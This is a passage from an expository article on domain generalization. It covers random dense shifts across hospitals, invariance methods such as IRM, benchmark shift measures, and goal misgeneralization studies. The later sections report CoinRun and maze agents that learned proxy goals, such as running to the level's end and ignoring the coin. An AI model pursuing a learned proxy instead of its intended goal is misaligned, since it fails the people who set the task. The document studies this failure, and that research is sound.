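independent ones. For K = 44, the number of tissues in GTEx, and ρ = 0.5, this effective number is 44/22.5, or about 2. (The correlations between the actual tissues vary widely, so the figure is only an illustration.)

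| Datasets (K) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 44 | 44 | 8.3 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The effective number of datasets never exceeds 1/ρ, however many there are. The formula applies to ordinary training because, as Jeong and Rothenhäusler show, a learner that gives the datasets weights β has an expected extra error on the target proportional to βᵀΣβ. With equal weights, this is proportional to the variance of the average shift.

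Shifts can have a correlation of 0.5 even when hospitals vary independently around a common centre. Suppose a group trains a model on 44 such hospitals and uses it at a 45th. The relevant shifts are the differences between each training hospital and the new one. All 44 include the new hospital's own deviation from the centre, so any two of them have correlation 0.5. Using 44 hospitals instead of one therefore only about halves the average squared shift, because the remaining half comes from the new hospital and pooling can't remove it.

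The effective number applies to averages, not to methods that compare environments. The part that all the datasets share cancels in a comparison, as in the model of hospitals with a shared component. If 44 shifts all have pairwise correlation 0.5, their covariance matrix has one eigenvalue of 22.5 and 43 of 0.5. None is zero, so comparing the datasets still exposes 43 directions.

Shifts can also average to zero without being in general position. Suppose 22 hospitals sharpen their images by a fixed amount and 22 others blur theirs so that every feature moves equally far the other way. The average shift is zero, which is close to ideal for pooling the datasets, but all the shifts lie along one direction. An estimate of the average correlation therefore can't establish that environments are in general position. The smallest eigenvalues of Σ would be more informative, because an eigenvalue of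 zero means that one dataset's shift is a linear combination of the others.

### What stays invariant

The random dense shift model changes the relation between features and labels everywhere. Jeong and Rothenhäusler work out by how much. Let A be a group of patients defined by their features, such as those whose X-ray shows a certain shadow. The average label in the group shifts by a typical amount of

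δ √(Var(Y | A)/P(A)).

In the example with 10,000 cells, δ = 0.005. If 20% of patients have the shadow and 80% of those have pneumonia, the share of patients with the shadow who have pneumonia typically moves by about 0.4 percentage points. In a group that contains 0.1% of patients, with the same share of pneumonia, the share moves by about 6 points.

The shift is zero only if everyone in the group has the same label. Any feature that predicts the label imperfectly therefore violates IRM's requirement, at least slightly. Feature matching fails similarly, because the mean of a feature among the sick patients also shifts. Jeong and Rothenhäusler note that under dense shifts "there might be no invariant representation".

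The model doesn't make some features more stable than others. Every function fixed in advance shifts in proportion to its own standard deviation, so once the features are on a common scale, the appearance of the lung is no more reliable than the marks left by the scanner. In the terms of the Gaussian model, every direction is spurious. A method such as ISR-Mean, which removes each direction in which the environments' averages differ, would remove more directions with each new hospital and never isolate a set of stable features.

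This makes it hard to use the evidence for randomness to support the theorems on few environments. The smoothed model of Chen and colleagues assumes that spurious features receive random noise in every direction and that invariant features receive none. The random dense shift model doesn't separate features in this way. A straight quantile plot supports the idea that shifts have many small components, but if the random dense shift model explains the plot, exact invariance fails. That model also allows any correlation between datasets, so a good fit doesn't show that each dataset's noise is independent of the others'.

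Approximate invariance may still be enough in practice. Suppose the link between shadow and pneumonia moves by half a percentage point from one hospital to the next, while the link between scanner and pneumonia moves by 30 points. Treating the first link as constant would cause little error. This works only if the large shifts affect just some features and are easy to distinguish from the small shifts that affect all of them. Jeong and Rothenhäusler expect that real shifts often combine sparse and dense changes.

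Under such a mixture, the usual assumption of unlimited data per environment becomes a problem, because a learner that requires perfect agreement would reject all imperfect features. With limited data, the small dense shifts may be indistinguishable from sampling error. With plenty of data, the learner would need a cut-off, as it does when it subtracts covariance matrices, and the theorems for exact invariance don't determine where to set it.

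### Functions chosen in advance and functions a network learns

All these tests use functions that the researchers chose, such as products of gene activities, shares of occupations and survey answers. A neural network learns its own functions, and it may learn one that differs between hospitals far more than a typical function does.

In the example with 10,000 cells, a function fixed in advance shifts by about 0.005 standard deviations. A function that is high in the cells that gained probability and low in the cells that lost it shifts by 0.5 standard deviations, 100 times as much. In general the ratio is √m, where m is the number of cells. So even if a thousand preselected functions give a perfectly straight plot, some other function may shift a lot.

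If the weights are random from cell to cell, finding that function requires enough data to estimate thousands of separate weights. Jin and Rothenhäusler describe random shifts as changes with no learnable representation. By that description, the differences between hospitals in the chest X-rays studied by Zech and colleagues have a large systematic component, because a network could almost always identify the hospital. The tests on genes, shops and surveys give no reason to expect differences between X-ray departments to be as diffuse as those between replication sites.

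The evidence is also narrow because it comes from tables and biological measurements, and because Rothenhäusler is an author of all four papers. Tests by other groups would add a good deal. A more direct test would be to measure how each feature of a trained network relates to the label at every hospital, then check how many directions the differences span. This would need many hospitals. Ten hospitals give nine differences, which could be enough to show that the shifts span only three directions, but not to tell whether they span 20 or 500.

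## Variation in benchmarks and training tasks

Most experiments in domain generalization use benchmark datasets whose environments differ in ways that people chose. The table lists six common image benchmarks, where environments are called domains.

| Dataset | Domains | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 4 | style (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) |
| Office-Home | 4 | style (art, clip art, product pictures, everyday photographs) |
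| VLCS | 4 | which of four older photograph collections the image comes from |
| DomainNet | 6 | style, from photographs to quick line drawings |
| Terra Incognita | 4, as commonly used | location of the wildlife camera |
| Camelyon17 | 5 | hospital that prepared the tissue slide |

Experimenters usually hold out one of the four PACS domains for testing, which leaves three training environments. Even all four domains give only three differences. A network's features typically have hundreds of dimensions, and almost any three differences in such a space are linearly independent, however the curators chose the domains. PACS would therefore pass a test of general position, but this wouldn't show whether further domains would add new directions.

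Whether domains are independent depends on how they were chosen, and here a few curators chose them by judgement. Nobody has defined a population of art styles from which to draw. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *OoD-Bench* that the field has implicitly assumed each domain to be distinct from the others. A curator who wants distinct domains and already has sketches will probably not add pencil drawings, so each choice depends on the earlier ones. A few domains chosen this way probably span more variation than the same number of independent draws would.

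The domains also differ greatly in difficulty. Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2020), in *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition*, report that ordinary training on three PACS domains and testing on the fourth gave 95.7% accuracy on photographs but only 67.7% on sketches. Four domains drawn independently from one population could easily differ this much, so the gap isn't evidence against a common population. But four accuracies are too few to predict the accuracy on a fifth style.

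Even the number of training domains is uncertain. Datasets such as PACS are too small to train a network from scratch, so researchers start from a pretrained network, and *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that pretraining can leak information about the test domain. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about web-scale training sets, which cover many of the styles that benchmarks treat as unseen.

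### Diversity shift and correlation shift

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to compare algorithms under equal conditions. Across seven datasets, carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best specialized methods. Ye and colleagues looked for an explanation in the datasets and divided the differences between training and test environments into two kinds. *Diversity shift* comes from feature values that occur in only one of the environments, such as the pencil strokes of a sketch. *Correlation shift* comes from values that occur in both but relate differently to the label, such as grass behind cows.

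Let z stand for the features that don't determine the label, and let p and q be the probability densities in the two environments. The definitions are

D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz,

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz,

where S contains the values of z found in only one environment and T those found in both. Both measures lie between 0 and 1. If colour agrees with the label in 10% of training images and 90% of test images, and both colours are equally common, D_div is 0 and D_cor is 0.8.

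Real datasets don't list the features in z, so Ye and colleagues train a network to predict which environment an image came from, given the image and its label, and take eight features from that network. They estimate the density of these features in each environment, assign points where either density is almost zero to S and points where both are clearly positive to T, and approximate the integrals by random sampling. For the colour example, the method gave a correlation shift of 0.67 instead of 0.8.

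| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Office-Home | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

Only the broad pattern is reliable. The figure for Camelyon17 exceeds the theoretical maximum of 1 and has an error of ±0.80. Single runs on PACS with other networks gave values as high as 2.68. ImageNet-V2 is an attempt to collect a new test set in the same way as the original ImageNet, so its high correlation shift is surprising. Part of that shift may be sampling error, because the method estimates a separate density for each class and ImageNet-V2 has only ten images per class.

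The pattern matters for the theorems on few environments because Gaussian densities are positive everywhere, so in the Gaussian model S is empty and every harmful shift is a correlation shift. By this measure, the datasets separated by style, camera or hospital contain almost no correlation shift. But Ye and colleagues sample the classes equally often in each environment before measuring. This removes differences in disease rates, which misled the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues.

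The correlation shifts in Colored MNIST, CelebA and NICO are large because researchers built them in. For CelebA, Ye and colleagues made hair colour the label and gender the spurious feature. Men make up 3.8% of the blond people in one training environment, 7.6% in the other and 50% at test. For NICO, the task is to distinguish animals from vehicles against backgrounds of snow, beach, forest and grass. Animals make up 2.4% of the snow pictures in one training environment, 4.9% in the other and 90% at test. The proportions are the same on beaches, while the proportions of animals and vehicles are reversed in forests and on grass. In each dataset, researchers set the whole correlation with a single number, so the shift is one-dimensional.

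Ye and colleagues compared 15 specialized algorithms with ordinary training, and none beat it overall on both groups of datasets. On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 60.2% and ordinary training 29.9%, but on CelebA, IRM scored 85.4% and ordinary training 87.2%. On NICO, the two were within each other's margin of error. Ye and colleagues connect these results to Rosenfeld and colleagues' finding that IRM may not help unless the test data resemble the training data. Another possible reason is that the training environments for CelebA and NICO differ by only two to four percentage points, compared with ten for Colored MNIST, and smaller differences take more data to exploit.

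Some benchmark designers avoid correlation shifts. *NICO++* (2023) compares nine datasets by covariate shift and concept shift (a change in the relation between image and label). It presents its own dataset as better for evaluation because it has the most covariate shift and the least concept shift.

### Benchmarks without harmful shifts

More recent work questions whether such datasets can test for shortcuts. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the training domains are also more accurate on the test domains, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. Some have taken it as evidence that spurious correlations rarely do harm. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue instead that the pattern arises because the benchmarks lack harmful shifts.

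A benchmark can contain a large spurious shift and still reward models for using the shortcut. In the first Gaussian example of a reversal, if the spurious mean drops from 2 to 1 in the test domain instead of changing sign, the classifier that uses both features is 91.0% accurate, compared with 84.1% for the invariant feature alone. Using both features is less accurate only when the spurious mean falls below 0.62.

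Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. They audit leading datasets and find that most still show accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes what such benchmarks leave out. In one set of chest images, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would miss untreated patients.

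A benchmark can also contain harmful shifts that do not show in its average score. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks and found groups of similar examples on which accuracy on the line does not hold. A single test domain may thus combine several shifts, some helpful to a shortcut and others harmful, so the number of domains is a poor guide to how many ways the data vary.

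IRM and feature matching fail to beat ordinary training on these benchmarks, but this is weak evidence against the theorems, because a method that removes a shortcut will score worse if the shortcut still predicts the label in the test domain. For the same reason, ordinary training's good performance on three art styles is weak evidence that three hospitals are enough.

### How many directions separate speakers

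Piratla and colleagues come closer to measuring the rank of domain differences. They give each domain i its own linear classifier on top of a shared network,

w_i = w_c + W_s γ_i.

The common part w_c is the same in every domain. The k columns of W_s are directions in which the classifiers may differ, and γ_i lists how far domain i moves along each. After training, the method uses only w_c on new domains.

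Many different splits fit the same classifiers, so they require w_c to be perpendicular to every column of W_s. They prove that this constraint identifies the correct common part if the domains vary enough. Their condition is equivalent to k + 1 of the vectors γ_i being affinely independent, so k directions again require at least k + 1 domains.

They tested different values of k on recordings of spoken words, with each speaker as a domain. The table gives accuracy in percent on new speakers. With k = 0, the method is ordinary training.

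| Directions (k) | 50 speakers | 100 speakers | 200 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.6 | 80.0 | 86.8 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 81.4 | 87.3 |
| 4 | 73.7 | 80.6 | 87.5 |
| 9 | 73.0 | 80.1 | 87.5 |
| 24 | 72.3 | 80.5 | 87.4 |

One direction worked best with 50 or 100 speakers. With 200, anything from 1 to 24 did about equally well. Accuracy measures how many directions are worth estimating, which may be fewer than the number along which speakers differ. Piratla and colleagues explain that a larger k removes more of what is specific to the training domains but also makes the estimate of w_c noisier. With few speakers, the noise could outweigh the benefit even if voices differed in dozens of ways. The results also don't include the share of the variation along each direction, so they can't show whether one direction dominates or many contribute similar amounts.

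The true structure is known for rotated images of handwritten digits. Piratla and colleagues trained on five angles from 15° to 75° and let the classifier vary between these domains along one direction (k = 1). The domain-specific part of the classifier separated the five domains in order of angle, with roughly the right spacing. At the unseen angles of 0° and 90°, accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 93.6% for ordinary training. They chose k = 1 because they expected rotation to have rank one, so the experiment shows that one direction helps but not whether a second would help further.

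### 100,000 levels with the coin in the same place

Video games can provide far more variation than image collections. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. A program generates each level from a numerical seed, so the number of levels is practically unlimited.

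In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels, rewarding them only for touching the coin. The agents learned to avoid enemies and obstacles in levels they had never seen. But when the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

Levels from separate random seeds are effectively independent draws, but they all come from a distribution in which the coin is always at the right-hand end. An environment is defined as a source of data, so the whole collection is one environment with 100,000 samples. Counting every level as its own environment doesn't help, because the link between the right-hand end and the reward is the same in all of them. Like the second spurious feature at the hospitals with means (1,1), (2,1) and (3,1), the coin's position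 doesn't vary, so a million more levels wouldn't show that it is spurious.

Independent levels can thus fail to be in general position, because a generator can vary randomly in 499 directions and stay constant in the 500th. Langosco and colleagues make the same point less formally, writing that "diversity of a different sort is needed".

Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels made agents pursue it far more reliably, and more randomization helped further. The incentive to learn the right goal was small. In a later replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained only with the coin at the end still touched it in 59.13% of randomized levels, mostly by running into it. At that rate, with 2% of training levels randomized, an agent that ignored the coin would miss it in about 41% of those levels, or 0.8% of all training levels. Other games may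 need more randomization, as two of the maze games of Abdel Sadek and colleagues did.

The same replication checked whether the 59.13% figure showed that the agent was pursuing the coin. A baseline agent touched the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the paper attributes the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reached the same conclusion with about 100 million training levels and ten training runs. Its agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible.

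Shah and colleagues then placed the training coin either at the very end of the level, as in a third of the levels, or 10% or 20% of the level's length before it. Agents trained this way found coins anywhere in new levels. This resembles the coverage principle for linear models, in which variation along a direction protects against larger shifts along it.

In a maze game, however, slight variation was not enough. Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. Agents improved as the region grew, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Exposing a direction slightly is therefore sometimes enough for a neural network and sometimes not, and these experiments don't explain the difference.

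### Randomizing on purpose

Designers can make the assumption of random shifts true for the features they choose to randomize, by drawing each one independently from a smooth distribution. This gives them an advantage over anyone who collects data from hospitals. They also rarely have too few environments, because a level generator can supply thousands.

*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) applies this idea to photographs. One model finds the object in each training image, a second traces its outline, and a third paints four new backgrounds around it. This should weaken any shortcut that depends on the background. But the object keeps its pose, lighting and sharpness, so a shortcut based on any of these would remain. The new backgrounds are generated from categories of prompts, so they vary only as much as the prompts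 and the image generator allow.

Designers can randomize only the features they think of. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) notes that earlier methods for reducing spurious correlations typically require knowing the spurious attributes in advance, and that common benchmarks come with those attributes already labeled. A method can therefore do well on Waterbirds because someone had already identified the background as the spurious feature.

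Observing a failure may not reveal which feature caused it. The CoinRun agent has one component that estimates future reward and another that chooses actions. The agent's shortcut was to run right, but its reward estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, which suggested that it had learned to seek the wall. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. A designer who relied on the reward estimates and moved only the walls would not have removed the shortcut.

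The goal object has many properties that may never vary separately. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a yellow diagonal line. The line's position was random throughout training, but its colour and shape always occurred together. When then given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agents went for the gem 89% of the time.

A feature that stays constant in training isn't necessarily dangerous. Shah and colleagues say that they designed many of their examples to fail, and suggest estimating what fraction of the features held fixed in training cause the wrong goal when they vary. Without that estimate, we can't use the number of fixed features to infer how often a training task will fail.

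Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, when building benchmarks. A pandemic changes a hospital's patients, staff and procedures at once, including in ways no designer would have listed. But such events are rare, and each adds few environments.
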